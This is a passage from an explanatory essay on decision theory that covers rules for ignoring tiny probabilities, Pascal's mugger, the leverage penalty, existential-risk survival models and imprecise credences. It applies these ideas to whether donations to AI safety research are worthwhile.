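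The draw saves about 10 billion people in expectation, nearly all of them because of the last number. A donor with Buffon's threshold wants to ignore that number and keep the rest, and she could try three rules for doing so.

Under state discounting, she ignores any state, or way the world could be, that is unlikely. If each number counts as a state, every state has a one-in-a-million chance, so she ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate.

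Under outcome discounting, she ignores unlikely outcomes. She keeps "nobody is saved", which has a 50% chance, and drops every other total because each has only a one-in-a-million chance. She therefore concludes that the draw is worthless, even though it saves someone half the time, and usually many thousands when it does.

Under tail discounting, she lines up the results from worst to best and cuts 1 in 10,000 off each end. This removes 100 of the numbers with which nobody is saved and the 100 best numbers, including the jackpot. With the remaining 999,800, an average of about 125,000 people are saved, which is a sensible answer.

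In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every possible payment is too improbable to count. The player could lower her threshold until some payments count, but this doesn't work for a dart thrown at a board where every point brings a different prize, because each point has a probability of 0.

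She could instead group the results, for instance by counting "between 1 and 100,000 people saved" as one outcome, but then her choice depends on how she draws the groups. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to AI causing extinction by 2100. If he treats extinction as one outcome, its probability is far above Buffon's threshold. If he divides the 5% evenly among the days left in the century, each day's chance is about 1 in 540,000, so he ignores every day's risk and therefore the whole 5%. Tail discounting avoids this problem because describing the results more finely doesn't change their order from worst to best.

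### A future too good to count

Another defect of outcome discounting is that it violates dominance. With Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving a million people is only as good as no chance of saving anyone, although the gamble can't turn out worse and might turn out much better. Yoaav Isaacs and others have objected to discounting for this reason. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse.

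Monton replies that expected utility theory has a similar problem. It assigns no value to a prize that someone wins only if a dart hits the exact midline, which has probability 0. A more constructive reply is to use the ignored outcomes as tie-breakers. If two options are equal after discounting, the donor compares them again with every probability included, and so prefers some chance of saving a million people to no chance.

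A tie-breaker applies only when options are tied. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that cost the same and could extend humanity's future beyond the billion years left on Earth. The table gives the length of humanity's future in billions of years.

| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

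Programme 1 is never worse than programme 2, and is better if event 2 happens. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%. A future of five billion years is then ignored under both programmes, because its probability is 2% under programme 1 and 1% under programme 2. After the remaining probabilities are scaled up, programme 1 is worth 1.03 billion years and programme 2 is worth 1.04 billion. Outcome discounting therefore favours programme 2, because programme 1 replaces a two-billion-year future that counts with a five-billion-year future that is ignored.

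With tail discounting, the donor cuts the same share off the top of both distributions, whatever mixture of fives and twos that share contains. This makes the programmes equal, so the donor chooses programme 1 by the tie-breaker.

### Paying to give up a choice

Kosonen shows that tail discounting is still vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone certainly worse off than she could have been. Suppose a trader cuts 1% off each tail and owns a gamble that pays $1 with 98% probability. In the other 2% of cases, she wins $1 or loses $1 million on the toss of a fair coin, but she may cancel the toss and get nothing.

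1. If the toss comes up, she will cancel it, because half a chance of losing $1 million is far above her threshold.
2. Keeping the gamble therefore means a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. Cutting 1% off the bottom removes only half the chance of nothing, so she values this at about 99 cents.
3. Without the right to cancel, she would have a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The loss lies entirely in the part she cuts off, so she values this at $1.
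4. She therefore pays a fraction of a cent to give up the right to cancel.

She could have had the same gamble for free by keeping the right and not using it. She would still pay no matter how large the loss was. Unlike the fanatic's trap with the blue and green coins, this trap doesn't require infinitely many possible results.

She could resolve beforehand not to cancel, but then, if the toss comes up, she must accept an even chance of losing $1 million to win $1. Kosonen thinks combining discounting with this kind of resolve leads to untenable results.

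### Fanatical verdicts or circles

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, raises a more general problem. In some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, so a discounter needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either gives fanatical verdicts itself or leads to circular preferences.

The draw from a million numbers shows how tail discounting can become fanatical. Suppose the 100 highest numbers each save 10¹⁶ people. The donor ignores all 100, so she still values the draw at about 125,000 lives. If one more number saves 10¹⁶ people, she ignores only 100 of the 101, so the value rises to about 10 billion lives. She would now forgo saving billions of lives for an extra chance of one in a million, which is a hundredth of her threshold. If the prize were large enough, an arbitrarily small extra chance would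 have the same effect.

State discounting can lead to circular preferences. In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and a person ignores states with a probability below 2%. She groups numbers into one state when each option pays the same for all of them.

- Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on 1, and $1 otherwise.

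She prefers A to B because A's 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. She prefers B to C because C's 1% chance is too small to count. But when she compares C with A, she treats the numbers 1 and 2 as separate states because C pays differently on each. Each has a 1% chance, so she ignores both and prefers C for its $1. She could compare all three options at once, but then removing an option she would never choose can change which of the others she prefers.

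According to Cibinel, a threshold that varies with context doesn't avoid the dilemma. Calling the threshold vague doesn't avoid it either, because the jump from 125,000 lives to 10 billion must then happen somewhere within the vague range.

### Small risks that add up

Someone fires a gun into the air to entertain a crowd of 20,000 people. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being hit by the falling bullet, which is below Buffon's threshold. If we ignore each person's risk, the shot is good for everyone. But the bullet has an 80% chance of hitting somebody. Kosonen uses a case like this to argue that people who ignore small probabilities can't judge a choice one person at a time, and must sometimes reject an option that is, by their own rule, better for each individual.

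The same thing happens to one person over time. Someone who accepts a 1 in 20,000 risk of death 100,000 times, ignoring it each time, has a more than 99% chance of dying from it. Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that people should evaluate similar choices together and stop ignoring the risk once the total is large enough. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives a formula for this: a person may ignore a probability p if she will face n such gambles in her life and n × p is less than 1. In this example n × p is 5, so she may not ignore the risk. The paper calls the limit of 1 somewhat arbitrary and says a cautious person might prefer 0.001. Grouping similar choices is a natural answer to repeated risks, but it doesn't help the trader who pays to give up her right to cancel, because she makes that choice only once.

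Other defenders look for a better reason to ignore an outcome than its low probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to determine their probabilities, which sometimes justifies rounding them down to 0. This argument applies to the mugger's magic powers but not to a lottery ticket, whose odds can be calculated.

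Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replaces the numerical threshold with a test of how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the risk to come about. Any ticket can win a fair lottery without anything abnormal happening, so under this test a ticket can't be ignored just because its chance of winning is one in a million. For AI, the question becomes whether a catastrophe would be an abnormal event or a normal result of building such systems, which is much of what people already disagree about.

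### Is AI risk below the threshold?

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) rejects three arguments that donors who ignore very small probabilities need not worry about the distant future.

One argument is that existential catastrophes are too improbable to count. This works for some of them. Kosonen puts the chance that a large asteroid causes human extinction in the next hundred years at 1 in 15 billion, far below Buffon's threshold. The argument doesn't work for AI on most published estimates. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold. Someone who believed the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million could ignore the risk under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but not under Monton's.

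Under tail discounting, even a much lower probability of extinction might count. Extinction is at the bottom of the ranking of outcomes only if nothing worse is likely enough. Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance of a future worse than extinction, because of human and animal suffering, and also of a better one. Extinction would then lie in the middle of the ranking, where tail discounting ignores nothing, however improbable. This preserves the concern about extinction, but it also means that tail discounting poorly captures the idea that people may ignore what almost certainly won't happen.

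### Without space settlement or digital minds

Most of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's largest estimate depend on space settlement and digital minds. The next argument is that if those are too improbable to count, the remaining future people may be too few to justify work on AI risk.

Kosonen compares two $10,000 donations. She assumes that one buys malaria nets and saves 2.5 lives, while the other supports AI safety and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. The AI donation does better if more than 25 billion people can be expected to live after the next hundred years. With a steady population of 11 billion and 80-year lives, humanity would reach that number in only 182 more years. Humanity's expected future is long enough if the annual risk of extinction stays below about 0.38%, or about 31% a century.

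Very long futures contribute almost nothing to this result. At an annual risk of 0.38%, humanity's expected lifespan is 265 years, and 264 of those come from the possibility of surviving through some or all of the next 2,000 years. Kosonen also thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain that space settlement and digital minds will never happen, since no known law of physics rules them out.

The weakest assumption is how much the gift lowers the risk. If $10,000 lowers it by a thousandth as much as she assumes, the future must hold 25 trillion people, which would take more than 180,000 years. Tarsney (2023), in a separate paper on how hard it is to predict effects on the far future, reaches mixed conclusions. Long-term work looks strong to someone who maximises expected value and is willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but a discounter is unwilling to rely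 on them.

### One donor or everyone together

The most serious challenge is that a donor's chance of making a difference is below the threshold, even if the chance of a catastrophe is above it. State discounting leads to this result if she distinguishes three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, her gift prevents one, or no catastrophe happens either way. On Kosonen's figures, the chance that her gift prevents a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that possibility, she must treat the gift as achieving nothing, so she should buy the malaria nets.

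Kosonen objects that these three states are an arbitrary choice. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and the donor need not lump together all the ones she might prevent. If she separates them by how much is at stake, the probability of each might fall below the threshold even when her total chance of preventing a catastrophe is high. This grouping also leads her to choose the worse space programme.

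Her main reply is that ignoring small probabilities can lead to disaster when everyone does it. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and a million crews can each launch a rocket at a small cost. Each rocket has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they all launch, they will almost certainly succeed. But each crew's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so if every crew ignores such chances, none launches and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, discounters must apply the threshold to what everyone can achieve together. Kosonen conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, which she considers large enough to count.

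Whether it is depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | AI extinction by 2100 (0.38%) | Effect of $1 billion (1 in 100,000) | Effect of $10,000 (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | counts | ignored | ignored |
| Condorcet | counts | counts | ignored |
| Monton | counts | counts | counts |

A single donor's chance of making a difference is above Monton's threshold, so she can't ignore it on those grounds, but even the billion dollars has only a tenth of the effect needed to reach Buffon's threshold. Kosonen's figure, however, assumes that the risk of catastrophe is only 0.1% and that the money removes a hundredth of it. If the risk is 5%, the same proportional cut lowers it by 1 in 2,000, which is above every threshold in the table.

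Applying the threshold to a group still lets its members ignore Pascal's mugger. If a billion people hand over their wallets, their chances of a reward aren't independent, because they all depend on whether he has magic powers. Together they are hardly more likely to be rewarded than one of them alone.

It is harder to say why a donor should care about the group's chances. A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's paper, objects that a donor can choose only among her own options, and that what everyone could achieve together isn't a feature of any of them. The donor might answer that she should follow rules that would work well if everyone accepted them, but the reader is unconvinced because she can't set other people's rules. She might also treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. The reader finds this plausible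 but thinks it would make enough difference only if her choice is also evidence about agents across a vast, perhaps infinite, multiverse. The reader thinks it fairly likely that we live in a multiverse of the right kind, and that concern for the far future can then survive discounting. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If it includes future generations or distant civilisations, the donor's decision depends on choices she knows nothing about.

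Kosonen leaves these questions open. She argues that if collective thresholds are defensible, discounting gives no reason to neglect the far future, and if they aren't, the case of the crews who let the asteroid hit shows that discounting is implausible. A discounter could accept the asteroid result, but he would have to accept similar results in familiar cases too. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to undermine the case for long-term projects without also undermining the case for fastening a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He still thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

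## Lower credences for larger claims

Someone with unbounded utility who ignores no probability, however small, can refuse Pascal's mugger if her credence in his promise falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. She can do this while maximising expected value and never using a credence of zero. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken the most promising way to justify refusing, but concedes that someone whose credences shrink with the stakes may still favour some long shots. She also needs a reason to lower her credence, because a credence should reflect how the world probably is, and the fact that she would otherwise have to pay is not evidence about the mugger.

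### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give larger claims lower credences. Yudkowsky (2013) calls it a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. If one person controls the fate of N others, almost everyone in that world is one of the N. As long as only a few people can control any one person's fate, at most about one person in N can control the fate of N others. So before considering any evidence about who she is, a person should give a credence of about 1/N to being in that position.

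The mugger's promise to save N lives is then worth

(1/N) × N = 1 life

whether N is a thousand or 3↑↑↑3, so he gains nothing by raising it. But one life for five dollars would still be a bargain, at a seven-hundredth of the price of saving one with vitamin A. It gets worse if the victim haggles. She can offer a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives, which the penalty makes 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one life in expectation.

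Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. If the mugger's story takes 40 bits to describe, its prior falls by a further factor of about a trillion, and his offer is worth about a trillionth of a life. The two penalties together also keep expected values finite, because each hypothesis can add no more than its simplicity weight, and those weights add up to at most 1.

Hanson's reasoning fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger promises the happy days to Pascal himself, so there is no crowd of N people. Pascal could count days instead, since he would meet the mugger on only one day of his enormously long life. But it is less obvious that he should reason as if he might have found himself on any of those days.

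### A hole in the sky

Yudkowsky mainly worries that the penalty makes people unable to learn. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) and his victim refuses because her credence is one in a googolplex. He then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. In practice, she still can't believe him, just as if her credence had been zero. She would need evidence a googolplex times likelier if he is honest than if he is lying, and the chance that her neurons have misfired and produced the whole scene is far greater than one in a googolplex.

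The same thing could happen in science. A physicist might find simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy and also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, none of whom will exist if we destroy ourselves first. A colleague who applies the penalty would have to reject the equations, however well they fit, because they imply that people alive today have too much influence.

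One reply is that evidence can change what she does even if it hardly changes what she believes. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Her credence then rises from 1/N to about a billion divided by N. His offer is now worth about a billion lives in expectation, so she pays. The result depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise, which seems right. Yudkowsky is still uneasy, because she pays while almost certain that it will do no good.

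Yudkowsky would rather reconsider the prior. If someone gave a claim a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, Bayes' theorem would put her new credence at about 10⁻⁹⁰. He thinks she should instead suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake. This breaks the formal rules, but he accepts that for reasoners who can't work out all the consequences of their own beliefs. To exploit this, the mugger would have to produce a hole in the sky, not just ask her to imagine one. But nobody has said exactly when a person should stop updating and start revising her priors.

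The penalty is much less of an obstacle when the stakes are real. Yudkowsky loosely puts the future of the reachable universe at 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. He estimates the prior probability of being among the few on whom so much depends at about 10⁻⁶⁸, the chance of guessing 226 coin tosses in a row. Ordinary experience can overcome that improbability, because only about 10¹¹ of those 10⁸⁰ centuries would include the experience of looking around a room on Earth. Most of the improbability lies in being an early inhabitant of Earth, and everyone alive has excellent evidence that they are one. The penalty therefore doesn't count much against a donor who thinks her gift might reduce the risk from AI.

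This reply is incomplete. Looking around the room shows a person that she lives on Earth, but not that 10⁸⁰ centuries of life will follow, because the room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. Whether the penalty should make her expect a short future depends on how people should reason from their own place in history. Yudkowsky worried that his proposal might have strange implications for such reasoning.

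### Adjusting unreliable estimates

A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that donors should compare charities in the same way. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted its ratings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews would then score about 3.97, and one with a hundred would score about 4.88.

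Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the spread of possible errors. Suppose a donor's prior for the value of an action is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. She then gets an estimate X, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation e. Her adjusted estimate is an average of m and X that gives more weight to the more precise one:

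adjusted estimate = (m/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

If m is 0 and s is 1, this simplifies to X / (1 + e²). Each of the three estimates in the table is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or double the estimate.

| Estimate (X) | Standard deviation of the error (e) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

More extreme estimates move the donor less because their error grows with them. When e equals X, the adjusted estimate is X / (X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so a mugger gets less by promising more. Unlike the Muggle, this donor can still respond to good evidence. For example, if the error in the second row were only 0.5, the adjusted estimate would be 8.

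The result depends on both bell curves. The prior gives a value of 10 or more a probability of about 1 in 10²³, which is a very confident belief to hold about charities before looking at any. The error also has to grow quickly enough as the estimate grows. An estimate of a million would be adjusted to about 1 if its error were 1,000, but only to 500,000 if its error were 1. The adjustment would therefore offer little protection if a mugger persuaded his victim that his figures were precise.

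Choosing the prior is also hard. BeerAdvocate knew the average score of a beer, yet its rankings still changed dramatically when it reduced the number of imaginary reviews. For a deworming charity, Karnofsky asks whether the right comparison is with other deworming charities, health charities or all altruistic spending. The choice is harder still for work on AI risk, because nobody has a list of past attempts to save humanity and their results. Karnofsky doubts that people can usually make the adjustment with a formula, and he trusts his intuitions against relying on rough estimates more than the model he built to explain them.

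Another reason to shrink estimates applies even if each one is as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. In its example, every option has a true value of zero. With a hundred such options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, but the person who chooses that option gets nothing. A donor who searches through many speculative projects for the one with the largest expected value is especially likely to pick one whose estimate is badly wrong.

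### How long humanity can expect to last

A donor weighing a claim about future generations can ask how likely humanity is to survive long enough for those people to exist, rather than relying on a general prior.

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving n more centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

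That is 4 centuries if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1% (or 5 and 100, counting the century in which extinction happens). At 20%, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is about 1 in 5 billion. The number of future lives grows in proportion to the length of the future, but the chance of lasting that long shrinks exponentially, so very long futures add almost nothing.

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses this model to argue that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to call its prevention astronomically valuable. Let v be the value of one century of human life. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v now and (1 − r)/r times v later, or v/r in total. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so its value is

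f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. If the risk starts higher, halving it is more likely to prevent extinction, but extinction would destroy less, and these two effects cancel out.

The values become astronomical again if later centuries are much better than this one, but only when risk is low. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as good as the present one.

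| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 billion |

If the risk is 20% per century and there is no growth, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

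Mathers (2025) explains in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David...* that an action that blocks one danger may leave others in place, and that humanity can survive for billions of years only if the total risk stays very low throughout. To have an even chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about 1 in 14 million per century. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a second paper, in which Thorstad argues that leading models leave out important parameters and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing the risk.

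### Will the danger pass?

A pessimist about this century can still expect a long future if she thinks the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Thorstad agrees that such a period could make reducing risk extremely valuable if it ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. The next table again gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk per century during the perils and no growth in value.

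| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the perils last 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before they end, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterward.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and so fast, even if humanity becomes wiser in the ways some writers expect, such as by acting as one instead of as rival nations. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does now. It would have twenty times as many as a country with 5% of the world's people, which might make it take extinction twenty times as seriously, but the argument requires a far larger reduction in risk.

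Others expect economic growth to help. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists worry mainly about new technology such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine built to deflect asteroids away from Earth could be used to send them toward Earth. And each country would rather leave the cost of protecting the world to the others.

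Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all such natural causes and 1 in 6 in total. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that takes control of Earth but can't deal with a few colonists on Mars.

### Effects that fade

Thorstad's models assume that extinction is permanent. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* adds the possibility that another intelligent species could eventually take humanity's place. Suppose a donor's gift helps humanity survive the next thousand years. A later catastrophe may destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. After either event, the gift no longer makes a difference. If these events happen at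 a rate of r per year, the chance that the gift still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million, using deliberately cautious figures for the second.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Health programmes in poor countries | 10,000 years of healthy life |
| Increase in humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Value of a surviving civilisation on Earth | 6 billion healthy years per year |
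| Start and speed of space settlement, if it happens | the year 3022, at a tenth of the speed of light |
| People supported by each settled star | 300 million |

He gets the second figure by supposing that everyone on Earth could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point if they worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

If humanity stays on Earth, the gift is worth roughly

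2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012 / r

healthy years. That exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one such event every 83 million years. If humanity settles space, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and the gift wins whenever r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds the second condition plausible but far from obvious, and the first very demanding.

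These thresholds depend heavily on how much the gift achieves. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in 10 billion and Earth came to support a hundred times as much value as it does today, the gift would be the better choice even if such an event happened every 170 years. Kosonen's assumption about AI safety donations implies an effect a hundred times larger than that. So someone can accept Thorstad's pessimism about the length of the future and still think reducing risk is a good use of money, as Thorstad acknowledges.

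### Uncertainty about the model

All these calculations use a single value for the risk, but even a small credence in a much lower one can change the answer completely. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but has a 0.1% credence that humanity will reach a time when it falls permanently to one in a million. Humanity could then expect to last about a million more centuries, so this possibility adds

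0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 centuries

to her expectation, which swamps the original 4.

Averaging raises the figure because expected length is roughly 1/r, where r is the risk, so a very small risk gives a very large number. Suppose she thinks four levels of risk are equally likely.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.2% | 499 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 |

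The average risk is about 5.6%, which on its own would give 17 further centuries. But the average of the four lengths is 1,388 centuries, and 90% of that comes from the last row, so her expectation depends mainly on the most optimistic level she is willing to consider.

Her uncertainty also creates something like a time of perils. If humanity survives ten more centuries, the 20% hypothesis will look much less likely, and her estimate of the risk in the next century will fall from 5.6% to 1.4%, even if nothing has become safer.

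Tarsney applies the same reasoning to his own model. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement a probability below one in a thousand. He thinks the same about the probability that, if settlement happens, the rate of nullifying events is at most one per million years. At those minimums, the probability of both is only one in a million, but that is enough to make the gift worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

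This defends the gift by relying on the kind of tiny probability that originally troubled people. The gift has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference, and most of its value depends on a further one-in-a-million scenario. Tarsney says that the deciding probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on some reasonable views and 10⁻⁸ or more on others. A donor with Monton's threshold would ignore the first probability and count the second. One reviewer suggested a credence as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in some of the paper's most ambitious space scenarios. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

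A critic can also accept the small credence but question which claim it applies to. Suppose the risk does fall to one in a million per century, but once every thousand centuries a new technology raises it back to 20% for one century. Humanity could then expect to last about 5,000 centuries instead of a million, and a 0.1% credence in this future would add only 5 centuries to humanity's expected survival time. The larger figure requires almost unbroken safety for a million centuries, which is a much stronger claim than "the danger will pass".

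More generally, the total stays modest if her credence falls by clearly more than a factor of ten for each tenfold drop in the risk. If it falls more slowly, the longest futures dominate the total. The disagreement is therefore much like the one about the mugger, though here people can at least argue about technology, politics and space travel rather than whether a stranger has magic powers.

### AI as the danger and the way out

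AI complicates the argument because people expect it to cause much of the present risk but also think it could end that risk. Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but he sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. This is a large omission because the idea is one of the few proposals for how the perils could end within a century or two.

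*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's argument, suggests that a benign superintelligence in sole control might permanently neutralise the other dangers, and that a credence of 5 or 10% in something securing humanity's long-term survival would be reasonable. If "securing" means a risk of one in a million per century, even a 5% credence adds 50,000 expected centuries. If the risk this century is 20%, cutting it by a tenth would then add about 1,000 expected centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in Thorstad's simplest model. This result doesn't depend on a tiny credence in a safe future, though a single donor's effect on the risk could still be tiny.

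But a system powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe could also cause one, or could lock in bad values. A million centuries under such values might be worth very little, or be worse than extinction. The 5% therefore has to be a credence that the future will be both lasting and good, which is harder to justify than a credence that it will last.

Tarsney expects changes to values and institutions to fade sooner than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo those changes or might have made them anyway. But if AI can hold one set of values in place for millions of years, influencing those values beforehand could have effects that last as long.

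## When no single credence seems justified

Someone with a 5% credence that AI will secure a long and good future would struggle to explain why she didn't choose 1% or 20%. Experts with much the same evidence about AI disagree by even larger factors. Some philosophers conclude that no single number is justified in such cases, and that a rational person shouldn't have one.

### Credences as ranges

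*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) proposes imprecise credences, which replace a single probability with a set or range of probabilities. Its model comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who thought beliefs should be no "more definitive or unambiguous" than the evidence for them. The model represents a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have exact credences about everything, all compatible with the evidence. If the members' credences in extinction by 2100 run from 1% to 20%, the person's credence is that whole range. She doesn't give each member a probability of being right, because that would reduce the range to a single average.

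Many people already bet as if they had such ranges. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People will often pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single credence explains this, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that a range does. If the chance of red lies between 30% and 70%, someone who values each bet at its lowest expected value will pay $30 for either colour, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn.

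### One policy, three rules

Suppose a government can spend $3.5 million on AI safety research. The research would make advanced AI easier to control, which would raise the chance of a good long-run future by 5 in a million. But some results would help companies build more powerful systems sooner. The government's advisers think this would lower the chance by between 2 and 7 in a million, and they can't narrow the range. The net effect is therefore between −2 and +3 in a million.

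If the government spent the same money on vitamin A supplements, it would save about 1,000 children. The table assumes that a good future contains 10¹⁶ lives and, for now, that the supplements don't affect the long run.

| Option | Lowest expected lives saved | Highest | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supplements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety research | −20 billion | 30 billion | 5 billion |

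Under the unanimity rule, which philosophers call maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if every probability function in her set gives the first a higher expected value. The government has no preference between the research and either doing nothing or the supplements, so it may choose the research or the supplements. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person choosing between the hike and the show. Even if the research also saved an extra 1,000 children, the range would still run from about −20 billion to 30 billion.

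Under the worst-case rule, the government picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so it funds the supplements. It would still fund them if the research might raise the chance of a good future by 3,000 in a million instead of 3. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

The worst-case rule can also favour the research, because it compares the overall chance of a good future under each option, not just how much an option changes that chance. Suppose the committee has two members. One puts the chance of a good future at 80% and thinks the research would lower it by 2 in a million. The other puts the chance at 50% and thinks the research would raise it by 3 in a million. The lowest chance is 50% without the research and 50.0003% with it, so the rule favours the research.

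Averaging gives a definite answer too. With equal weight on the two ends of the range, the research raises the chance by 0.5 in a million and beats the supplements easily. But if the weight on the favourable end is w, the average effect in millionths is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

which is positive only if w is above 40%. The advisers had no reason to choose one number within the range, and they have no better reason to choose a value for w.

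### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Every action has unknown effects, but Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that most of them don't stop us from choosing by consequences. Suppose a man helps an old woman across the road. He delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they later conceive, and those children's lives will affect the world far more than the woman's safe crossing. The good and bad effects won't cancel out. If a million independent effects of equal size each have an even chance of being good or bad, the number of good effects will typically differ from the number of bad ones by around a thousand.

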